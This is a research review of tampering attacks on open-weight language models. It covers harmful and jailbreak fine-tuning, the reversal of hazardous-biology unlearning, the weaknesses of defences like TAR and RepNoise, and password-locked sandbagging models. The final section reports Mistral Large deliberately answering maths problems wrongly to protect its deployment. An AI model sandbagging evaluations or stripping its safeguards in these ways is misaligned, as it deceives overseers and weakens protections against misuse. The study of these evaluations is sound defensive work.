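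Six of the nine attacks are harmful fine-tunes. Three of these are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak to each harmful example so that the model learns to comply with it. Two more attacks are benign fine-tunes on text from books, and the last is Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack.

For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, the team ran 40 trials. A search program chose settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps, using the results of earlier trials. If trial $i$ has a StrongREJECT score of $H_i$ and an MMLU-Pro score of $A_i$, and the model scored $A_0$ on MMLU-Pro before the attack, the reported result is

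$$\max_{1\le i\le 40} H_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad A_i \ge 0.9\,A_0.$$

Every model's worst score across the attacks exceeded 0.74. The table gives the mean score for each harmful fine-tune.

| Harmful fine-tune | What distinguishes it | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Jailbreak-tuning that sets helpfulness against safety | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | Updates every weight | 0.82 |
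| LoRA | Trains only a small correction to the weights | 0.81 |
| Backdoor | Jailbreak-tuning with a fixed trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Multilingual | Examples translated into French | 0.76 |
| Style modulation | Jailbreak-tuning with wording about the style of the answer | 0.76 |

The competing-objectives attack scored highest on 14 of the 21 models, but plain fine-tuning was nearly as effective. The original jailbreak-tuning experiments hid a small share of harmful examples among harmless ones, as a customer of a fine-tuning service might. Hossain and colleagues used only harmful examples, because an attacker who has the weights doesn't need to hide the training data.

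The embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, although Schwinn and Geisler had broken similar models on every request. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since StrongREJECT also rates how specific and convincing an answer is. The embedding attack was also run without a search for better settings, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tune. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that attacks on embeddings are less dangerous than attacks on weights.

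The benign fine-tunes also raised harm scores, and the models lost little ability. Li and colleagues likewise found that harmless samples can weaken the safeguards of chat models. They also found that some direct weight-editing attacks worked on earlier models but had less effect on recent open ones, so a ranking of attacks may soon be out of date.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether larger models better resist harmful LoRA training, running 30 trials with only 64 examples. Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 versus 0.83 for Llama 3 8B, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 versus 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. With the competing-objectives attack, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores only from about 0.63 to 0.7. If the examples were supplying the harmful knowledge, a nearly fiftyfold increase should probably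 have raised the scores more.

### Harmful answers from damaged models

Without the limit on lost ability, the highest harm score could come from a badly damaged model. Full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59 to 18 per cent. Guessing among the ten options would score about 10 per cent. A high StrongREJECT score did not show that a model this damaged was dangerous.

MMLU-Pro is a reasonable but incomplete measure of this damage. When an attack lowered the MMLU-Pro score by at least a tenth, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and instruction-following usually fell by as much. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, showed no such relationship. The limit can therefore filter out broken models, but it can't show that a tampered model would be useful in a laboratory.

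A model's ability also affects comparisons between models that pass the limit. The smallest pretrained Qwen3 model averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, and the 8-billion-weight version averaged 0.84. The smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. Its lower score isn't evidence of stronger safeguards, since the two models refused about equally often, 12 and 10 per cent of the time.

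### Defences at full strength

Most of the five defended models, including those with circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, did about as badly as the ordinary Llama 3 8B. The main exception was trained with Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. TAR lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, and the model still refused 38 per cent of the time after malicious attacks, compared with 10 per cent for the ordinary model.

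But the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. It often failed to give its answer as a letter, which the test requires. When a judge model marked the full responses instead, the score rose to 0.24, still far below the others. The ability limit doesn't detect this damage because it compares each attacked model with its own earlier score, which is already low if the defence has damaged the model.

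Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. Two reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 0.1 and still left average harm scores of at least 0.70. Four others had almost no effect on Llama 3 8B Instruct or Qwen3-8B. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average harm score on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not lower it on the other two models.

One of the four, Booster, shows why a defence may work only against small attacks. In outline, it minimises

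$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\lambda\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}})\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful answers. The term in brackets measures how much an attacker would gain from one training step of size $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. The defence limits the gain from the first step, but a full attack can take hundreds.

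The team therefore tested Booster and a version of TAR against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2 per cent harmful. They first tuned each defence against that attack, then searched for the best attack on the defended model. Booster reduced the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama 3 8B. The TAR version reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Against full-strength LoRA training, every defended model still scored at least 0.82. These defences might help a fine-tuning service whose customers mix a few harmful examples into their data, but not a developer who releases the weights.

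Defences can also look stronger than they are because of how their developers test them. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a defence that trains a model to turn its hidden states for harmful text into noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code presented the examples in the same order every time. When Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the attack with the examples shuffled, some random orders broke the defence.

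TAR also failed under different random seeds. Its developers had claimed that a version meant to stop attackers recovering hazardous knowledge could withstand up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but they had reported only marginal benefits for refusal. Small changes to the training software, attack settings or prompt format could also make both defences much less effective.

An attacker may not need to train the model, so a defence that only makes training harder may be of little use. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defences Without Fine-tuning* tests abliteration and supplying the first few words of the answer on models with defences against harmful fine-tuning. These attacks raised success rates from under 10 per cent to between 16 and 97 per cent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance.

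### Scores that vary between identical runs

Random variation also affects measurements of harm after benign fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on two harmless datasets. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested 150 saved models, including those from a further experiment, on 440 unsafe requests.

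In the most extreme case, the same set-up produced models that complied with 73 or 82 per cent of requests, depending on the seed. The same saved model could also score differently when the team repeated the test, because token sampling was partly random. A researcher who trains one model with a defence and one without could easily mistake a nine-point difference for an effect of the defence.

Compliance rose after training on either dataset, but much less when the Llama model trained on its own answers to the same questions. This suggests that the new content or format mattered more than training itself. Fraser and colleagues call their models instruction-tuned, but the versions they link to appear to be pretrained models without chat training. If so, the models rarely refused before the fine-tuning, and some of the rise may come from learning to answer questions at all. The variation between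 seeds matters in either case.

### Ranking models that all fail

The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights in the 21-model comparison had average harm scores between 0.82 and 0.85 under malicious attacks. This 0.03 range is a third of the spread that Fraser and colleagues saw between random seeds, although their score measures something different. Taking the best of 40 trials makes the attack more realistic but favours trials that scored well by luck. The larger differences between models mostly reflect ability, as with the smallest Qwen3 model and the damaged TAR model. The final score is therefore a poor way to rank safeguards for models of similar ability.

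The number of steps to failure might distinguish them better. Jiang and colleagues' dissociated models failed in fewer steps than the originals, and a test after 100 steps would probably have missed this difference. But an attacker can take larger steps or use more examples per step, so a step count is meaningful only when these settings are fixed.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, score the whole run instead. They multiply safety by ability at regular intervals and add up the results:

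$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^1 \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Ability}(t)\,dt,$$

where $t$ runs from the start of the attack to the end. A model that holds out for 400 of 500 steps therefore scores higher than one that fails after 50, if their abilities are equal. Of 11 models, TAR came last at 0.145, because of its lost ability.

However, multiplying safety by ability can hide which of the two was low. A constant safety of 0.9 with an ability of 0.35 gives 0.315, and so does a safety of 0.45 with an ability of 0.70. Dahlgren and Muhamed also measure safety as the share of WMDP-Bio questions a model gets wrong, so a model can appear safe because it never knew much biology. The version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, that difference is too small to rank them.

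A more useful number would be the lowest cost at which any attack $a$ reaches a chosen level of harm $h$ without ruining the model:

$$C(h) = \min_a\big\{\text{cost}(a) : H(a)\ge h,\; A(a)\ge 0.9\,A_0\big\}.$$

Testers can estimate the resources needed to remove refusal training by searching for the best attack within each of several budgets and repeating the promising ones with different seeds. Any successful attack they find gives an upper bound, because another may need fewer resources. The estimate will also need updating as attacks get faster. *Badllama 3* puts the computing time needed to remove safeguards at hundreds of hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

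Qi, Wei and colleagues compare a safeguard to a home safe certified to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A burglar has to spend that time on every safe, but one person who breaks an open-weight model can share the result with everyone. Making the attack a hundred times more expensive might deter hobbyists but not stop a single well-funded group. A fine-tuning service is more like the safe, because each attacker has to start from the protected model and pay for the training.

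## Eleven attacks on models trained to forget hazardous biology

For a closed model, a successful tampering attack matters mainly as evidence of what prompts might do, and that evidence needs to be checked against actual prompts. Che and colleagues ran the main direct check. They trained models to forget hazardous biology, tried eleven attacks on each, and compared how much knowledge tampering and prompts recovered.

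### Sixty-five models

All the models came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The team applied eight unlearning methods, using 1,600 excerpts of hazardous biology as the text to forget and up to 1,600 Wikipedia excerpts as the text to retain. Gradient difference (GradDiff) raises the loss on the biology excerpts and lowers it on the Wikipedia ones. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to imitate one that lacks knowledge of the subject. Random Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) scrambles the hidden states that hazardous text produces and preserves the others. The fourth method adds latent adversarial training to RMU. PullBack & proJect (PB&J) looks for projections of the hidden states that do a lot of damage on hazardous text and little elsewhere. The other three methods are representation rerouting, which applies the circuit-breaker method to biology, and RepNoise and TAR, which are defences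 against fine-tuning.

The team saved each model at eight evenly spaced points in training, for a total of 64 checkpoints, and added a TAR model that its developers had released.

Five of the attacks change only the text. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to search for tokens. BEAST builds a string with a search guided by token probabilities. In a version of PAIR, another language model writes and revises the added text. The team wrote the fifth by hand.

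The other six tamper with the model. Two add vectors of limited length to the standard instruction that precedes every question, one at the embeddings and one at layer 5. Another prunes the least important 15 per cent of the weights. A benign fine-tune uses Wikipedia text, and two harmful fine-tunes use biology papers, one with LoRA and one updating every weight. Tampering also took less computation. A GCG attack took at least 5,120 forward passes through the model, while most of the fine-tunes took 16 training steps or fewer.

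Since nobody can test attacks that don't exist yet, the team used the prompt attacks to stand in for unforeseen ones. None of the unlearning methods had used prompt attacks in training.

### Scoring what a model forgot

To allow for damage to the model, the team's unlearning score subtracts lost general ability from lost hazardous knowledge. If $W$ is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, $U$ is general ability, $M$ is the original model and $M'$ the unlearned one,

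$$S(M') = \frac{[W(M)-W(M')]-[U(M)-U(M')]}{W(M)-0.25}.$$

The 0.25 is the accuracy expected from guessing. A model scores 1 if it does no better than guessing on hazardous biology and keeps all its other abilities, and the original model scores 0. Half of $U$ comes from MT-Bench, which rates long answers and so measures fluency. Two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and AGIEval, contribute a quarter each.

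Representation rerouting lowered WMDP-Bio from 0.70 to 0.26 and $U$ from about 0.65 to 0.64, so its score is $(0.44-0.01)/0.45 \approx 0.96$, the highest of the eight. TAR lowered WMDP-Bio nearly as much, to 0.28, but its MT-Bench result fell from 0.78 to 0.12, close to the 0.1 that Che and colleagues give as the baseline for a random answer. That drop lowered $U$ by 0.38, leaving TAR with a score of $(0.42-0.38)/0.45 \approx 0.09$.

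Tests of general ability can miss damage to subjects close to the forgotten one. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied RMU to Llama 3.1 8B and measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Perplexity didn't change on Wikipedia, but it rose about 100-fold on texts about related subjects that the model was supposed to still know, and about 10,000-fold on hazardous biology and computer-attack texts.

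### Predicting prompts and staying above them

Tampering could help the tester of a closed model in two ways. It could predict which models prompts will break, or it could supply a figure that prompts rarely exceed. Let $T_m$ be the rise in WMDP-Bio accuracy that tampering produces in model $m$, and $P_m$ the rise that prompts produce. Prediction needs a correlation, so that $T_m$ tends to be high where $P_m$ is high. A cautious estimate needs

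$$T_m \ge P_m$$

in nearly every model. Neither property implies the other. If tampering always recovered exactly half as much as prompts, the correlation would be perfect and every estimate would be too low. If it recovered 0.4 from every model, the estimate would be safe in most cases but would not distinguish a fragile model from a sturdy one.

Different attacks supported the two claims. Gains from the embedding attack, the hidden-state attack, pruning and benign fine-tuning correlated with gains from prompt attacks. The two harmful fine-tunes gave the cautious estimate, since the better of them matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models.

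The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided a private prompt attack as a harder test. Only the institute's researchers on the project knew how it worked. Pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with the attack's success, but more weakly overall. Fine-tuning matched or beat the attack on 60 of the 65 models, leaving five exceptions, up from one.

The figure of 64 out of 65 is less impressive than it sounds. Without running the experiment, a tester could assume that unlearning had removed nothing and predict that some prompt would bring each model back to 0.70. That prediction would also almost never be too low. Fine-tuning improves on it only when it gives a low figure for a model that really does resist prompts.

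The comparison also favoured fine-tuning. The team used the better of two fine-tunes for each model but generally averaged the results of several GCG and AutoPrompt attacks, even though a real attacker would keep the best prompt.

### What each method gave back

For each method, the team reported the saved version with the highest unlearning score. The gains below show how much the most successful attack of each kind raised that version's WMDP-Bio accuracy.

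| Model | WMDP-Bio before attack | Gain from best prompt attack | Gain from best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
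| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Tampering gains matter most for an open-weight model. They were at least 0.31 for every method except TAR, and TAR's resistance is of little use because the resulting model can barely write a fluent answer.

The knowledge also came back quickly. Che and colleagues report that they reversed unlearning within 16 fine-tuning steps, although they also list three biology fine-tunes that ran for 25 or 50 steps. A single update on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. So little data could not teach a model hazardous biology. Even the longest runs used at most about 205,000 tokens, compared with 305 million in the harmful fine-tunes in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

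Other teams have had similar results. In an experiment by Łucki and colleagues, described in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, training an RMU version of another model, Zephyr 7B, on five samples from the retain set raised its accuracy from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent, close to the original's 64.4. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods against fine-tuning on WMDP-Bio, and none prevented relearning once the attacker tried enough learning rates. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) likewise found relearning much more effective than prompt attacks on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors.

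*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports better results from a newer defence, which it adds to an unlearning method called negative preference optimisation (NPO), again on Zephyr 7B. After relearning on 60 hazardous samples, the model trained with NPO alone answered 63 per cent of WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and the defended model answered 36 per cent. But 60 samples is a small attack. The durability claims for RepNoise and TAR did not hold when other researchers changed the attack settings, so this defence also needs independent tests with different settings.

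### The pessimism objection in numbers

In the same table, tampering looks like far too harsh a test for a closed model. Against representation rerouting, the best tampering attack gained 0.40 and the best prompt attack 0.02. The gains were 0.47 and 0.14 against ELM, and 0.31 and 0.08 against RMU. A developer who rejected every method with a tampering gain above 0.30 would be left with only TAR.

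The methods rank differently under tampering than under prompts, which is a worse problem than the size of the gap. If tampering results were always 0.3 too high, a developer could still use them to choose between methods. But among the six methods that left a working model, RMU had the smallest gain from tampering and the second largest from prompts. A developer would therefore prefer RMU to representation rerouting based on tampering, but the reverse based on prompts.

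The correlation between the two columns of gains is about 0.47 across those six methods, and about −0.65 without ELM, which has the highest gain in both. Five or six pairs of rounded numbers can't establish a relationship in either direction, and Che and colleagues don't claim that harmful fine-tunes, usually the strongest tampering attacks, predict in this way how well prompt attacks work. But a developer choosing an unlearning method would be comparing finished models like these.

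RMU's apparent advantage in resisting tampering might have disappeared if the team had found a better fine-tuning attack. Their RMU model regained 0.31 of the 0.44 it had lost, or 70 per cent, whereas the one that Łucki and colleagues attacked regained 94 per cent, although the base models differ.

The gains from prompt attacks are also imprecise. WMDP-Bio has fewer than 1,300 questions, so each accuracy score has a standard error of about 0.01, and gains of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be chance. RMU's gain of 0.08 is too large to explain that way. But the best prompt attack also added 0.05 to the score of the original Llama, which had not been trained to forget anything, so a good prompt may help a model with test-taking in addition to helping it remember the answers.

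### Prompts that came later

The pessimism objection also depends on the five prompt attacks being close to the worst a user could do. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested the same eight methods with simple changes to the questions. They rephrased questions as conversations or poems, translated them, replaced technical terms with variables, and put irrelevant text in front of them.

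Irrelevant Hindi text raised the accuracy of an ELM version of Zephyr 7B from around 30 per cent to 57.3 per cent. The original Zephyr scored 66.5. The rise of about 0.27 is nearly twice what the best prompt attack had added to ELM on Llama 3, and it took no gradients. It is still smaller than the 0.47 that tampering recovered there. The earlier tampering result had given a fair warning about ELM, and the first set of prompts had understated the danger. (Che and colleagues had also tried translated prompts, but dropped them because they consistently failed.)

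Jang and colleagues found no significant change with any of their prompts for RMU, representation rerouting and PB&J, though tampering had recovered at least 0.31 from each on Llama 3. If nobody finds a better prompt, the tampering results will have been false alarms for closed models. But the prompts were simple rewordings, and a more determined search might find better ones.

Gradient-guided searches may be a poor test of these methods. RMU and its relatives scramble hidden states, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) argues that this is likely to give an attacker uninformative gradients. The search in the invented model on a line failed for the same reason. An evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the most successful prompts, needs no gradients. *REBEL* (2026) used one to recover answers from unlearned models that had scored near chance on WMDP.

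Whether such gains amount to recovered knowledge depends partly on how testers score the answers. Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal, who both worked with Che, also co-wrote *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. Their team tested an enhanced version of GCG on WMDP-Bio and found 53.9 per cent accuracy when they took the most probable of the letters A to D as the answer. When the model had to write out its answer, accuracy was 26.3 per cent, little better than without the attack. Similarly, fine-tuning largely restored accuracy when the team scored letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, particularly for models unlearned with NPO.

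The format can also hide knowledge. Jang and colleagues found that only about 40 per cent of RMU's answers were a valid letter, and that roughly 40 per cent of those were correct. They gave every other answer the guessing score, which produces an overall figure of

$$0.4\times0.4+0.6\times0.25 = 0.31.$$

A model that answers in the wrong format can therefore get a score that understates its knowledge. The gains in the table also come from a multiple-choice test, so some of them may reflect a restored ability to answer in that format. A gain of 0.40 would then overstate how much biology a user could get from the model in conversation.

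A prompt might even supply the answers. Kirk, Gal and their colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test itself and used it to optimise a prefix. That prefix raised the accuracy of the original model, which had not been trained on the test, from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They also calculate that a prefix of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 or so needed to specify 55 per cent of the test's answers. As with the embedding attacks, though, this capacity doesn't explain how a search could find the answers to held-out questions. The experiment is better evidence that a rise in accuracy alone doesn't prove a model had kept the knowledge.

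### Whether the correlations reflect a shared weakness

Che and colleagues also looked for patterns in how much each of the eleven attacks gained on each of the 65 models. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined scores that reproduce most of the variation in a larger set. Three components accounted for 89 per cent of the variation. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, any three components would have accounted for about 27 per cent.

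The team takes this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms, but part of the overlap comes from including similar attacks. The five prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, so they provide much less information than five independent attacks would. Correlations between tampering and prompt attacks were generally weaker, which the team interprets in an appendix as a sign of different mechanisms. The most important component mainly separated the two harmful fine-tunes from all the other attacks, so the attacks that recover the most knowledge also behave least like prompt attacks.

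Some of the correlation may simply reflect how much each version of a model has forgotten. An attack can recover only the accuracy a model has lost, so an early version that has forgotten little will show small gains under every attack. Suppose prompts always recover a tenth of the lost accuracy and tampering recovers nine tenths. Three versions that had lost 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would gain 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 from prompts, and 0.09, 0.18 and 0.36 from tampering. The correlation would be perfect, but the ordinary WMDP-Bio score would predict the prompt gains just as accurately as the tampering gains would.

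The six working models in the table had all lost between 0.38 and 0.46, so this effect mostly disappears among them, and no dependable correlation remains. Including each model's accuracy before the attack as a predictor would show how much the tampering results add to the prediction.

The team partly addressed the problem by weighting the models by unlearning score, so versions that had forgotten little or were broken counted for less. TAR's best version, with a score of 0.09, had about a tenth of the weight of representation rerouting's, with a score of 0.96. The weighting is sensible for studying successful unlearning, but it makes the correlations depend on the few methods that score well. The 65 models also come from one base model and, apart from the released TAR model, from only eight training runs. Successive versions from the same run are not independent, so the team doesn't treat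 its $p$ values as formal tests.

A stricter analysis tested how well the regression predicted the worst prompt attack on models from an unlearning method left out of the data used to fit it. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from $r=0.77$ to $r=0.83$ when tampering attacks were allowed among them. The share of variation explained therefore rose from $0.77^2 \approx 0.59$ to $0.83^2 \approx 0.69$.

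Some of this improvement may come from having more combinations to choose from. The team counted the institute's private attack as a sixth prompt attack and held out one at a time, which left five prompt attacks as possible predictors. There are five ways to choose four of them. With the six tampering attacks added, there are

$$\binom{11}{4} = 330.$$

The team reports the best combination in each case. The larger pool includes every combination in the smaller one, so its best result can't be worse.

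The team notes that the improvement might instead be too small. The two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, had a correlation of 0.88, so when one was held out, the other could nearly take its place. A new attack might have no such close match among the tester's prompt attacks, and tampering might then help more. Tampering didn't consistently help predict the average success of prompt attacks, as opposed to the worst case.

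Prediction was also harder on a different set of questions. Models' scores on the AI Security Institute's own test of hazardous biology ability had a correlation of 0.64 with their scores on WMDP-Bio. After the team accounted for that correlation, the WMDP-Bio gains from most types of tampering were weakly related to the remaining differences in scores on the institute's test. The exceptions were pruning and benign fine-tuning. A tampering test may therefore help predict how well a new attack works on the same questions without predicting performance on a different task.

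### Nine models trained to refuse

Che and colleagues repeated the study on the other main defence, refusal training. They tested nine versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that differed in this training, including one that its makers had trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning did better than the best of the five prompt attacks on every model except that one. There was no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and the success of prompt attacks, but nine models are too few to rule one out. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

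The results were different for Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. Tampering success correlated well with Cascade's success (with the same caution about nine models) but didn't generally exceed it, so it wasn't a cautious estimate of what the most realistic attacker in the study could do. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* states that fine-tuning attacks set an upper bound on the success of other attacks, citing the work with Che. Cascade is a counterexample for refusal, and there were exceptions even among the unlearned models. The fine-tunes were optimised for single questions, whereas a user can build on a model's earlier replies.

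The survey by Beyer and colleagues provides a larger sample for refusal. It covered 33 open models from six families, so its results don't depend on one base model. Across families, embedding attacks had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the combined prompt attacks, and forcing the model to begin its response affirmatively had a correlation of 0.79. Plain harmful requests ranked the models better than either method.

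Harmful fine-tunes can work in quite different ways. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one copy of the Llama 2 7B chat model on ten examples of compliance with harmful requests, and another on ten examples that gave the model a new identity and made it open its answers by introducing itself. Both copies' harmfulness scores rose from about 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

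The team then looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones, using the difference of means described earlier for refusal. In the original model, the two were easy to tell apart from about layer 14 onwards. In the copy trained on harmful examples, the difference faded sharply after layer 19. In the copy with the new identity, it stayed as clear as in the original, so this copy still represented the request as harmful and complied anyway. When the team began the copies' answers with a refusal, both had trouble continuing to refuse, but the one with the new identity almost always went on to give harmful content.

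Che and colleagues cite a study by Leong and colleagues when they warn that tampering and prompt attacks may not share mechanisms. Leong's study supports this warning only indirectly, because it compared fine-tunes with each other and not with prompts. But it shows that two fine-tunes with the same harm score can damage different parts of the process that leads to a refusal. If a prompt attack works by hiding the harm in a request, a fine-tune that damages the model's ability to recognize harm might help to predict whether the attack succeeds, while one that damages another part might not. A tester who runs only one kind of fine-tune can't tell from the harm score which kind of prompt attack it resembles.

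## Models built to hide a known ability

When fine-tuning restores hazardous biology knowledge in an unlearned model, researchers can't tell how much of that knowledge had survived unlearning or how much the attack missed. They can avoid this problem by testing attacks on a model with a known hidden ability. They take a model that is good at some task, train it to do badly unless it receives a secret signal, and try to recover the ability without the signal. If the model scores lower after the attack than it does with the signal, the attack missed part of the ability. If the attack also raises the scores of models with no hidden ability, it produces false alarms.

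Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer might train a model to sandbag in order to avoid regulation, or a model might sandbag without anyone intending it.

### Password locks

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that the ability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know such a prompt. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself, so a tester may ask the model to translate like a professional but may not paste in a dictionary.

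To create such models, the team fine-tuned existing ones on two kinds of example:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\ \text{weak answer})\}\ \cup\ \{(\text{password}+x+\text{password},\ \text{strong answer})\}.$$

The model learns to answer a problem $x$ well when the password surrounds it, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Most of the training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, which should stop the model from treating any odd sentence as the password. The locked models had about seven billion weights, and the models they imitated usually had one billion. The tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining what is wrong with code, and the multiple-choice questions in MMLU.

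On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred demonstrations. The team suspects this is because a multiple-choice answer is less informative than a written one, and a choice among four letters carries at most two bits. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have recovered an ability the model already had.

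Some of the effect occurred because almost any training weakened the locks. Training on the weak model's own answers raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks, though much less than training on good demonstrations did.

Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations did not always recover the hidden ability. When trained on answers from Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own score with the password, however many answers they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this result weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities in Claude 3, because those tests used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The same problem will arise whenever a model's hidden ability exceeds that of whoever writes the demonstrations.

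Unlocking usually carried over to other subjects. After training on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, the models regained their performance on the rest. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent. A model locked on both programming and mathematics recovered on both after training on either one. Unlocking carried over even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

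If testers have no good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own successes. In one version, called expert iteration, the model answers 640 problems, trains on the 64 best answers, and repeats. If 1 per cent of its answers are correct at first, about six of the 64 chosen answers, or 10 per cent, will be correct. If the model learns to match that rate, its next 640 attempts will include 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. The method fails if the model never answers correctly, because it then has no correct answers to train on.

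Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code explanations. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a one-billion-weight model that was very bad at math. It generally failed on models trained to produce random tokens. Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations often helped.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues used the circuit-breaker training described earlier to build more resistant locks for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to the summary by Taylor, Black and colleagues in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), steering failed on these models, but fine-tuning still recovered the hidden abilities. A tester who used only steering would have underestimated what the models could do. Circuit breakers had shown much the same weakness as a defence against harmful requests.

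### Adding noise to the weights

Fine-tuning on demonstrations requires somebody to write them. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried a method that needs no examples, adding random numbers to a model's weights. Such damage should lower an honest model's score. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever suppresses the ability before it destroys the ability itself, so a rise in the score suggests deliberate underperformance. The team measures the rise by the improvement ratio

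$$\phi = \frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score at any noise level. They repeated the test with five sets of random numbers and kept the highest ratio. Even an honest model can therefore score a little above 1 by luck.

The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest versions of the models, and between 1.18 and 10.3 when the team told the models to underperform. Two password-locked models had ratios of 5.0 and 3.1 without the password, and 1.00 and 1.01 with it. A simple classifier using only this ratio distinguished sandbagging from honest behaviour with 96 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

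A high ratio doesn't always mean that the noise recovered an ability. Some models had instructions to get most answers wrong. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows the answers could score 5 per cent by avoiding them. Noise that made its choices random would raise that to 25 per cent, a ratio of 5. This would still expose the sandbagging, because a model has to know the answers to score so far below chance, but the noise wouldn't have restored its ability to answer correctly. Random guessing can't explain the rises on GSM8K, however, because its school mathematics problems have no answer options.

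Tice and colleagues also found a model that did badly without being told or trained to. They asked Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights, to do its best on a mathematics test. Before each question, it was given a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It answered 20 of 30 problems correctly, and its reasoning described wrong answers as a way to protect its deployment. Two versions with added noise solved all 30.

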